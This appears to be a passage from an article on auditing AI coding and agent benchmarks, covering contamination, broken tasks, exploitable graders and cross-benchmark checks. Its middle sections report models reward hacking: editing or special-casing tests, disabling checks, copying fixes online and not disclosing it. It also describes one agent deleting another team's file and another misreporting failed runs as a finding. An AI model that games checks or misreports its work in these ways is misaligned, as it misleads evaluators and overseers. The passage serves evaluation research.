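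For Claude 4 Sonnet, this left 174 of the 500 Verified tasks as probably clean. One leading system built on that model solved 76.8% of all the tasks and 70.1% of the clean ones. But the clean tasks are also harder, perhaps because large fixes are more likely to be rewritten later. An engineer would need one to four hours for 14% of the clean tasks, compared with 8% of the full set. If the clean tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, the system would score about 74% on them, so difficulty explains more than half of the drop.

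Wu and colleagues stress that the leading systems' scores fell by more than 20% in relative terms on tasks that take one to four hours, but that figure is based on at most 25 clean tasks. The system in this example solved 14 of 42 such tasks overall and 6 of the 25 clean ones, so solving two more clean tasks would have nearly closed the gap. They also found that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% for models of 2023 to 5.2% for those of 2025. This is more informative because it suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix.

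Anthropic checks for memorised solutions by having a Claude model compare each finished patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it was memorised, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model looks for identical code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A companion page, *SWE-bench*, adds that Anthropic removes a task from every model's score if any one model's patch looks memorised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a coding benchmark that goes beyond fixing issues. Passing solutions differed a good deal from the gold patches, but the paper notes that this does not rule out contamination.

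Patches can also be similar for reasons other than memorisation. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study of SWE-bench, which found that the solution to 32.67% of successful patches was already in the issue or its comments. *Cross-Context Verification* instead runs the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model's answers will vary more if it is reasoning from scratch than if it is recalling a solution.

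| Method | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | The questions give away the answer | Memories that the questions fail to bring out |
| Comparing patches with the gold patch | The issue contains the fix or allows only one sensible fix | A remembered fix written differently |
| Repeating the task in separate sessions | An easy task leads to the same fix each time | A remembered fix that varies in its wording |
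| Disguising the code | Unfamiliar names make the task harder | A fix that the model remembers from the issue alone |
| Checking whether the fix predates the training cutoff | The model trained on the fix but did not retain it | A fix that appeared in older copies of the code and later disappeared |

Dates show whether exposure was possible, and questioning the model shows what it can recall, but only disguising the code measures an effect on the score. A careful auditor would use at least one method of each kind and compare the results task by task.

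### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench. Each comes with a list of requirements and any function names the tests rely on, which should prevent cases like the Pylint one.

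Soon after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent reviewer audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with help from Claude and judged Pro worse than Verified. The most common problem was lenient tests. In one task, people were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests came from a faulty version of the project and would have rejected a correct solution. A second reviewer went through the whole public set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

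The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

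OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts correspond to the narrow and wide tests of the earlier audit. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case where the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents considered it the main flaw in 4.1%.

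Neither count includes anything the first filter missed, and overly lenient tests are especially easy to miss. This may be why the independent reviewer, who chose tasks at random, found so many more lenient tests.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had already raised concerns in May. It had ten model configurations attempt 30 of the Pro tasks and used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

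### Scale AI's revised version

Scale AI in effect responded in October 2026, when researchers there and at Reflection AI published a revised benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
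| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, but many of the repairs were small changes to the scripts that run the tests, or short additions to the instructions about details that a model might well have guessed. The total therefore doesn't mean that 66% of the tasks were impossible, which would have limited every model's score to 34%.

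Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions to match the tests and removed tasks whose tests were wrong. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote code from the corrected instructions. They kept the correction only if that code passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to find missing requirements, because reviewers who have read the tests may not notice what the instructions leave out.

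They also prevented agents from downloading solutions during the test and from tampering with the grader, which the next section covers. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on the new version's 642 tasks, 99.4%. Each of the four tasks it failed was solved by another leading system. These scores may slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because Dan and colleagues used those models' failed attempts to find faulty tasks. The models may also have memorised solutions in training, which the new precautions cannot prevent.

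### Why scores exceed the ceiling

If flawed tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect solver can score no higher than the share of sound tasks, the honest ceiling described earlier. Verified has 82 flawed tasks out of 500, so its ceiling is 83.6%. Pro's ceiling is 72.6% by the agents' count of flawed tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' count.

Several models have scored higher than that. R&D World (2026) collected scores from the reports that developers publish with new models, and Claude Mythos 5 had the highest in June 2026, with 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. The model must therefore have passed many of the flawed tasks. It failed about 22 of the 500 tasks on Verified, so even if all of those were flawed, it passed about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks.

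Some scores on Verified cover fewer than its 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, leaving out some that would not run properly. A model that scores 80% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23 would score 76% on the full set. Omitted tasks do not explain the scores of the newest Claude models, since Anthropic tested its later releases on all 500.

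Low-coverage tests are the easiest explanation to check. They don't stop a perfect solver from passing, so they should not lower the ceiling. Without them, the agents count about 170 of Pro's tasks as too strict or misleading and the engineers count about 180, so the ceiling rises to 77% or 75%. Datacurve's results imply a similar ceiling of 76%, since the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions. That estimate comes from only 30 tasks, but all three ceilings are below 80.3%.

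| Model | Verified score | Flawed tasks it must have passed (of 82) | Pro score | Strict or misleading tasks it must have passed (of 170 or 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 60 | 80.3% | 26 or 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 | 80.0% | 24 or 34 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 52 | 77.8% | 8 or 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 | 69.2% | 0 |

These are minimums. A model that failed some sound tasks must have passed more of the flawed ones.

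Weak tests can't explain the scores on Verified, because at least 75 of its 82 flawed tasks have tests that are too narrow or too wide.

Models may have guessed some of the hidden requirements. For example, `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model might think of it. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 Pro tasks whose instructions they had corrected. With the original instructions, every system had failed 18 of them, but at least one had solved each of the other nine. If Mythos 5 solved all of Pro's other tasks, it needed to pass only 15% to 20% of the strict or misleading ones to reach its score. On the same assumption, it needed to pass 73% of such tasks on Verified, which is harder to explain by guessing.

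Some models also looked up solutions during the test. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, more than enough to raise a model's score above the ceiling. Models differ widely in how often they look for solutions online. With open network access, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on only 5% of tasks. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. None of this shows whether the model that scored 80.3% looked up solutions in that run.

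Evidence of memorisation in training is weaker for Pro than for Verified. OpenAI's February probe found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. However, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April OpenAI was attaching a note about signs of memorisation to its own model's Pro score.

The auditors may also have counted too many flaws. Scale AI's audits flagged 200 tasks (apparently by coincidence, the same number as OpenAI's agents), and the engineers rejected 45 of those flags. If a fifth of OpenAI's strict or misleading tasks were sound, Pro's ceiling would be 80% or 81%, and Mythos 5 could have reached its score by solving every sound task and no others. But 26 of the 45 rejected flags were for instructions thought to give away the solution, so the error rate for flagging strict tests was probably lower than a fifth.

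For Pro, then, a few lucky guesses and some overcounting could explain the whole gap between the score and the corrected ceiling. Memorisation may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the scores. The gap on Verified is much larger, and there six engineers had reviewed each task and a second team had checked their findings. Some of those tasks were probably just very difficult, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of them as "extremely difficult or impossible". Even so, passing 60 of 82 is hard to explain without some knowledge of the original fixes. OpenAI may have added to that knowledge by publishing the missing function name from the Pylint task and the missing parameter from the Django one in its audit.

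OpenAI could make it clearer whether models had memorised solutions by listing the flawed tasks each model passed and the hidden requirement in each. A pass would be weak evidence of memorisation if the tests require an obvious function name, but strong evidence if they require the exact wording of a warning. Outsiders cannot compile this list because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI has not published its task-by-task findings for either audit.

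## Checking whether a program can score without doing the task

The coding audits found that weak tests can pass an incomplete fix. Some graders also pass programs that have not attempted the task. To check for this, the auditor runs the whole benchmark with a program that returns nothing, another that answers at random, and a third that always gives the same answer. Random guessing should score about 25% on four-option questions. An empty program should score close to zero on an agent benchmark, where a model uses tools over many steps to do a task such as booking a flight or repairing code. For games, including those in ARC-AGI-3, the equivalent check is a program that presses buttons at random.

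### Programs that do nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, under which creators should publish the score of a trivial agent. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, the grader could not reliably tell whether the agent had completed the task. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or could not pass even with it.

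τ-bench tests how well an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, the customer wants something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that never replies passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

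An auditor can't subtract 38 points from each agent's score, because a good agent also earns those points by refusing. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks. It may have passed every refusal task and 35% of the others, or no refusal tasks and 97% of the others. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these cases.

Other weaknesses only show up if the program produces output. τ-bench marks a few answers by checking whether the response contains the right text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes those too. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, compares each program's output with the correct output on random inputs. One of its calculations subtracts 2 from a number and replaces any negative result with 0. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a program that always returns 0 passes.

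The checklist also recommends running a program that carries out the reference solution, which should pass every task. This can reveal tasks that mark a correct solution as a failure. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered a leading open agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

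### Programs built to cheat

A harder test is to write a program that looks for ways to score without doing the tasks. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for eight agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program solved no tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

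The team then automated the search. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool in which an AI coding agent studies a benchmark's software, lists its weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point, and only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. The team applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, and its programs achieved near-perfect scores on nine. OSWorld was one of the nine, so a program could cheat on more of it than the 73% found in April.

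BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Several of these arise because the agent and the grader are not kept separate. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the grader accepts test results from an environment that the agent's code can alter. Some benchmarks leave the answers where the agent can find them, in a file or at a public web address. Others use checks that ignore most of a response, such as a keyword search. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affect either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a full score.

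### Did models get their published scores this way?

These results do not show that any published score is false. BenchJack's agent had access to the benchmark's software and instructions to find a loophole, whereas a model taking the test is told to do the task and may never look for the grader.

Some records support this objection. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own past tests for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, it found that OpenAI's o3 had passed 2 of 498 tasks by reading a newer version of the code, and that o4-mini had passed 5 with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real fixes. Removing those passes would lower the two scores by 0.4 and 1.0 points. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, several models edited the tests but gained nothing, because the grader restores the original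 tests before marking. The scores were therefore accurate partly because the grader was well protected.

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes from the project's history. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

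In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and examined all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. About 15% of these runs were cheated passes, whereas Kouremetis puts the rate in CAISI's logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at 0.3%. The difference between the two rates is not a clean measure of change over time, because the later study used newer models and a person or program examined every transcript individually.

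The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to, though each had only 23 runs per prompt, so the increase could be due to chance.

Both models and people can unfairly raise a benchmark score. The *leaderboard integrity update* from the creators of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole and "cheating" for people who alter the benchmark or give their agent task-specific help. A transcript of the model's actions may not show what people changed before the run.

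### Tasks that no honest solver can pass

An auditor can measure how readily models cheat by giving them tasks with no honest solution, so that any pass means the model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm problems.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In the one-off version, a test might expect the answer 3 where the description implies 2. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that expects a different answer for the same input. The researchers kept only the SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests rejected both the original fix and an empty one, so a model that had memorised the original fix would fail.

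The models could read and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or made any comparison with their answer return equal.

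Small changes to the setup made a large difference on the conflicting tasks:

| Tasks and setup | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Algorithm problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions and a way to ask for human help | 9% | 12% |

The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

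These rates do not apply directly to ordinary benchmark scores, because a model can pass an ordinary task without cheating. Standard SWE-bench also hides its tests from the model, and when Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, successful cheating fell almost to zero. A model that passes an impossible task has broken its instructions, but in some cases it may have treated the tests as the real specification, as many programmers do.

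Seeing another agent's cheat accepted can also make a model more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six leading models. Agents were told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. An auditor should therefore check whether the harness lets agents see each other's work.

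### Cheating on everyday tasks

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The tracker averages each model's cheating rate across the scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 8.0%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%.

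The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean less. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%, so two scenarios could account for all of Gemini 4 Neon's rate.

Gray Swan also counts behaviour that would not raise a benchmark score. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. So a rate of 8% doesn't mean that 8% of a model's passes on another benchmark are false. An auditor can still use the rates to decide which models' transcripts to read first.

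### How a transcript turns suspicion into a finding

A transcript records the task instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in an analysis of almost 6,400 transcripts that pass rates leave all of this out. An auditor might start with odd patterns in the scores. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggest investigating agents that succeed only on difficult tasks, since they may have found a shortcut.

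To establish that a model cheated to pass a task, the auditor has to find an action that broke the rules or bypassed the task, and show that the pass depended on it. Two of CAISI's logs show clear cases. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge, searched it for the secret answer, and submitted that answer in its next turn. In the other, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but disabled the check instead. Claude Opus 4 looked through a project's history and saw later changes, but never the fix for its own task, so CAISI did not count this as successful cheating.

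Long transcripts are slow for people to read, so auditors often have models read them first. CAISI (2025) gave each transcript to three models, which rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that cheating had occurred, and reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed each successful cheat. The reviewing models were more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

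*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was very good at detecting clear cheating on algorithm problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. Cheating is harder to detect in more complex work. On ImpossibleBench, model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

The confirmed count therefore usually understates the cheating. Suppose reviewers flag 40 of a model's 400 passes and people confirm 30 of them. If the reviewers catch between 42% and 65% of cheating, the true number of passes that involved cheating is between about 46 and 71. As with answer keys, people can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the unflagged passes.

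Evaluators cannot rely on a model to disclose its own cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a more encouraging result, with an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, but an auditor who relied on those rationales would still miss more than a quarter of the episodes. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

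### Repairing the benchmark and the scores

The most important repair is to run the grader where the agent can't reach it and to treat everything the agent produces as untrusted. Creators should also remove answers from the agent's files, including project histories that contain the fix. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI now runs coding tests offline and, in cybersecurity tests, limits internet access to software installation and a list of approved sites. A complete ban could make some cybersecurity tasks unrealistic, since people who do this work look things up.

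Repairs need testing with a new attack. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the ten benchmarks, nearly all of the original cheating programs stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, they found that the patches had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their basic design did not separate the agent from the grader. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. A different attacker might still find vulnerabilities that BenchJack missed.

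In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple protections reduced the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, without lowering the rate of honest success. On SWE-bench, however, Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, probably because agents could no longer check their work. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised them.

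Old scores need correcting too. Suppose a model passed 80 of 100 tasks but cheated on 20 of those. Counting the 20 as failures gives a score of 60%, while discarding them gives 60 out of the remaining 80, or 75%. The first method understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the 20 honestly. The model that copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro often could have. The second method probably overstates the model's ability, because models may cheat more on tasks they find hard. Rerunning the 20 tasks with the loophole closed gives a better estimate, if the old model is still available.

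If it isn't, the auditor needs the original transcripts. SWE-bench publishes logs for its leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could find fixes in the project histories, outsiders could check which past results this had affected.

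## Checking whether the gain appears outside the benchmark

A score can pass all these checks and still reflect overfitting to one kind of task. If a model has become better at fixing software, it should also do better on other coding benchmarks, and programmers should find its work more useful. Exploiting a loophole or matching wrong answers in one benchmark's key would not improve those other results. The auditor therefore looks for the same gain elsewhere, usually starting with related benchmarks because those scores already exist.

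### Comparing a jump with related benchmarks

A rise from 30% to 80% may take a small improvement in ability on one benchmark and a large one on another. To put benchmarks on a common scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so that models go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them. Ho and colleagues estimated these values from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

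On their scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a gap of about one year's progress among leading models. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 30% for GPT-4.5 and 80% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1, it predicts 45% and 59%. A 50-point jump would be ordinary if the slope were 4, but if it were 1, the jump would be far larger than we would expect from the models' other results.

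An auditor can estimate a model's capability from its other scores, predict its score on the suspect benchmark, and compare that with the real one. The estimate should exclude the suspect benchmark, because an inflated score would raise its own prediction. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation. The predictions are less reliable for new benchmarks on which nearly every model has scored close to zero, which is also where sudden jumps tend to happen. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, so the next strong model may beat its prediction even if nothing is wrong.

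A score well above the prediction may also come from specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on work with images. But memorised fixes could also have raised Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified.

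One way to check is to compare results on several benchmarks of the same skill. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A flaw in a single mathematics benchmark would be unlikely to produce that pattern. A gain on only one benchmark could still be an early sign of a new ability, as ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-1 was for reasoning models.

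### When related benchmarks share a flaw

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This is partly because the data include models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Comparing models released at about the same time is a stricter test.

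Two benchmarks may also agree because their questions share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed with benchmarks of other capabilities as strongly as with each other. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, produced more agreement than a shared subject.

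Desai and colleagues also compared pairs of benchmarks answer by answer. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them, first using a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks, then a separate estimate for each. If the single estimate predicts the hidden results as well as the separate ones do, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same ability. That ability could still be skill at multiple-choice questions, so an auditor should include comparison benchmarks in a different format.

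Training data that covers both benchmarks is harder to avoid. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both take tasks from public software projects, so a model's training data from GitHub may include fixes for tasks in both. A high score on Pro therefore only partly confirms that a high score on Verified reflects progress. Exposure to one benchmark can also raise the score on another, as it did in the Olmo 3 experiments.

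Developers may also train for many benchmarked skills at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in its benchmark data, and offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or many separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want them. Scores would rise together in both cases, but in the second, gains on ten benchmarks would be weak evidence of a gain on an eleventh that no developer had prepared for.

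A second, weaker factor separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at multi-step tool use and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees this as slight evidence for separate abilities. It suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on, but outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to identify such tasks.

The strategy game Slay the Spire and its sequel provide a rough version of such a test. The original came out nearly a decade ago, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the 2026 sequel. The sequel's setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Moving to the sequel multiplied the players' odds of winning by about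 3.4 and Astra's by about 2.6. If the human estimates are right, playing a less familiar game hurt Astra's performance fairly little.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Real work is a stronger test because it has no benchmark format or automatic grader. In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand some regular work tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. The organisation then ran a larger study that gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

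People graded the results against the standards Epoch AI sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the marking list, not that the model did 65% of the job, since the items it met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the limit on response length set so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

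GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead in that October round with 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. Again, none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on data centre analysis, so work below the staff standard can still be worth paying for. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings.

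The 17-point gap is hard to interpret with so few tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across them, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. The true gap could then be from about 2 to 32 points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation. A model whose strength is mathematics might gain more on the index than on Epoch AI's ordinary work.

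Hong and colleagues had also removed the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on the rest. An auditor who wants to measure progress should keep such tasks in the total.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified allows a more direct comparison, because its tasks come from projects whose maintainers still review code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. They decided whether they would merge each patch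 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their code on only about 21%. Those figures overstate the difference, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 68%, which raised the average to just over 30%. The remaining gap was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. By this estimate, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

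METR calculated its standard error as if the 68% acceptance rate for gold patches were exact, but with only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches and been more willing to accept them, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. Human programmers can normally revise their work after a review, but the models had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

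Merge rates can be lower than benchmark scores and still rise just as fast, so a gap between them does not show that the rise in scores was false. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the data don't establish whether merge rates rose more slowly. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks passed rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many of the new passes were working fixes with poor code quality, so the newer model had improved, but by less than its score suggests.

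Another way to measure usefulness is to see how much people get done with a model's help. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, when leading models could complete 40% to 52% of Verified's tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that Fable 5 helped more than Opus 4.6, but only on this one task.

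### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, the outside evidence supports the rising scores much more strongly. Errors in FrontierMath left some doubt about what high scores on it meant, but an open problem avoids the main difficulties because it has no published solution to memorise and no answer key that could be wrong. If the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, lenient grading is not a risk either, and people only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

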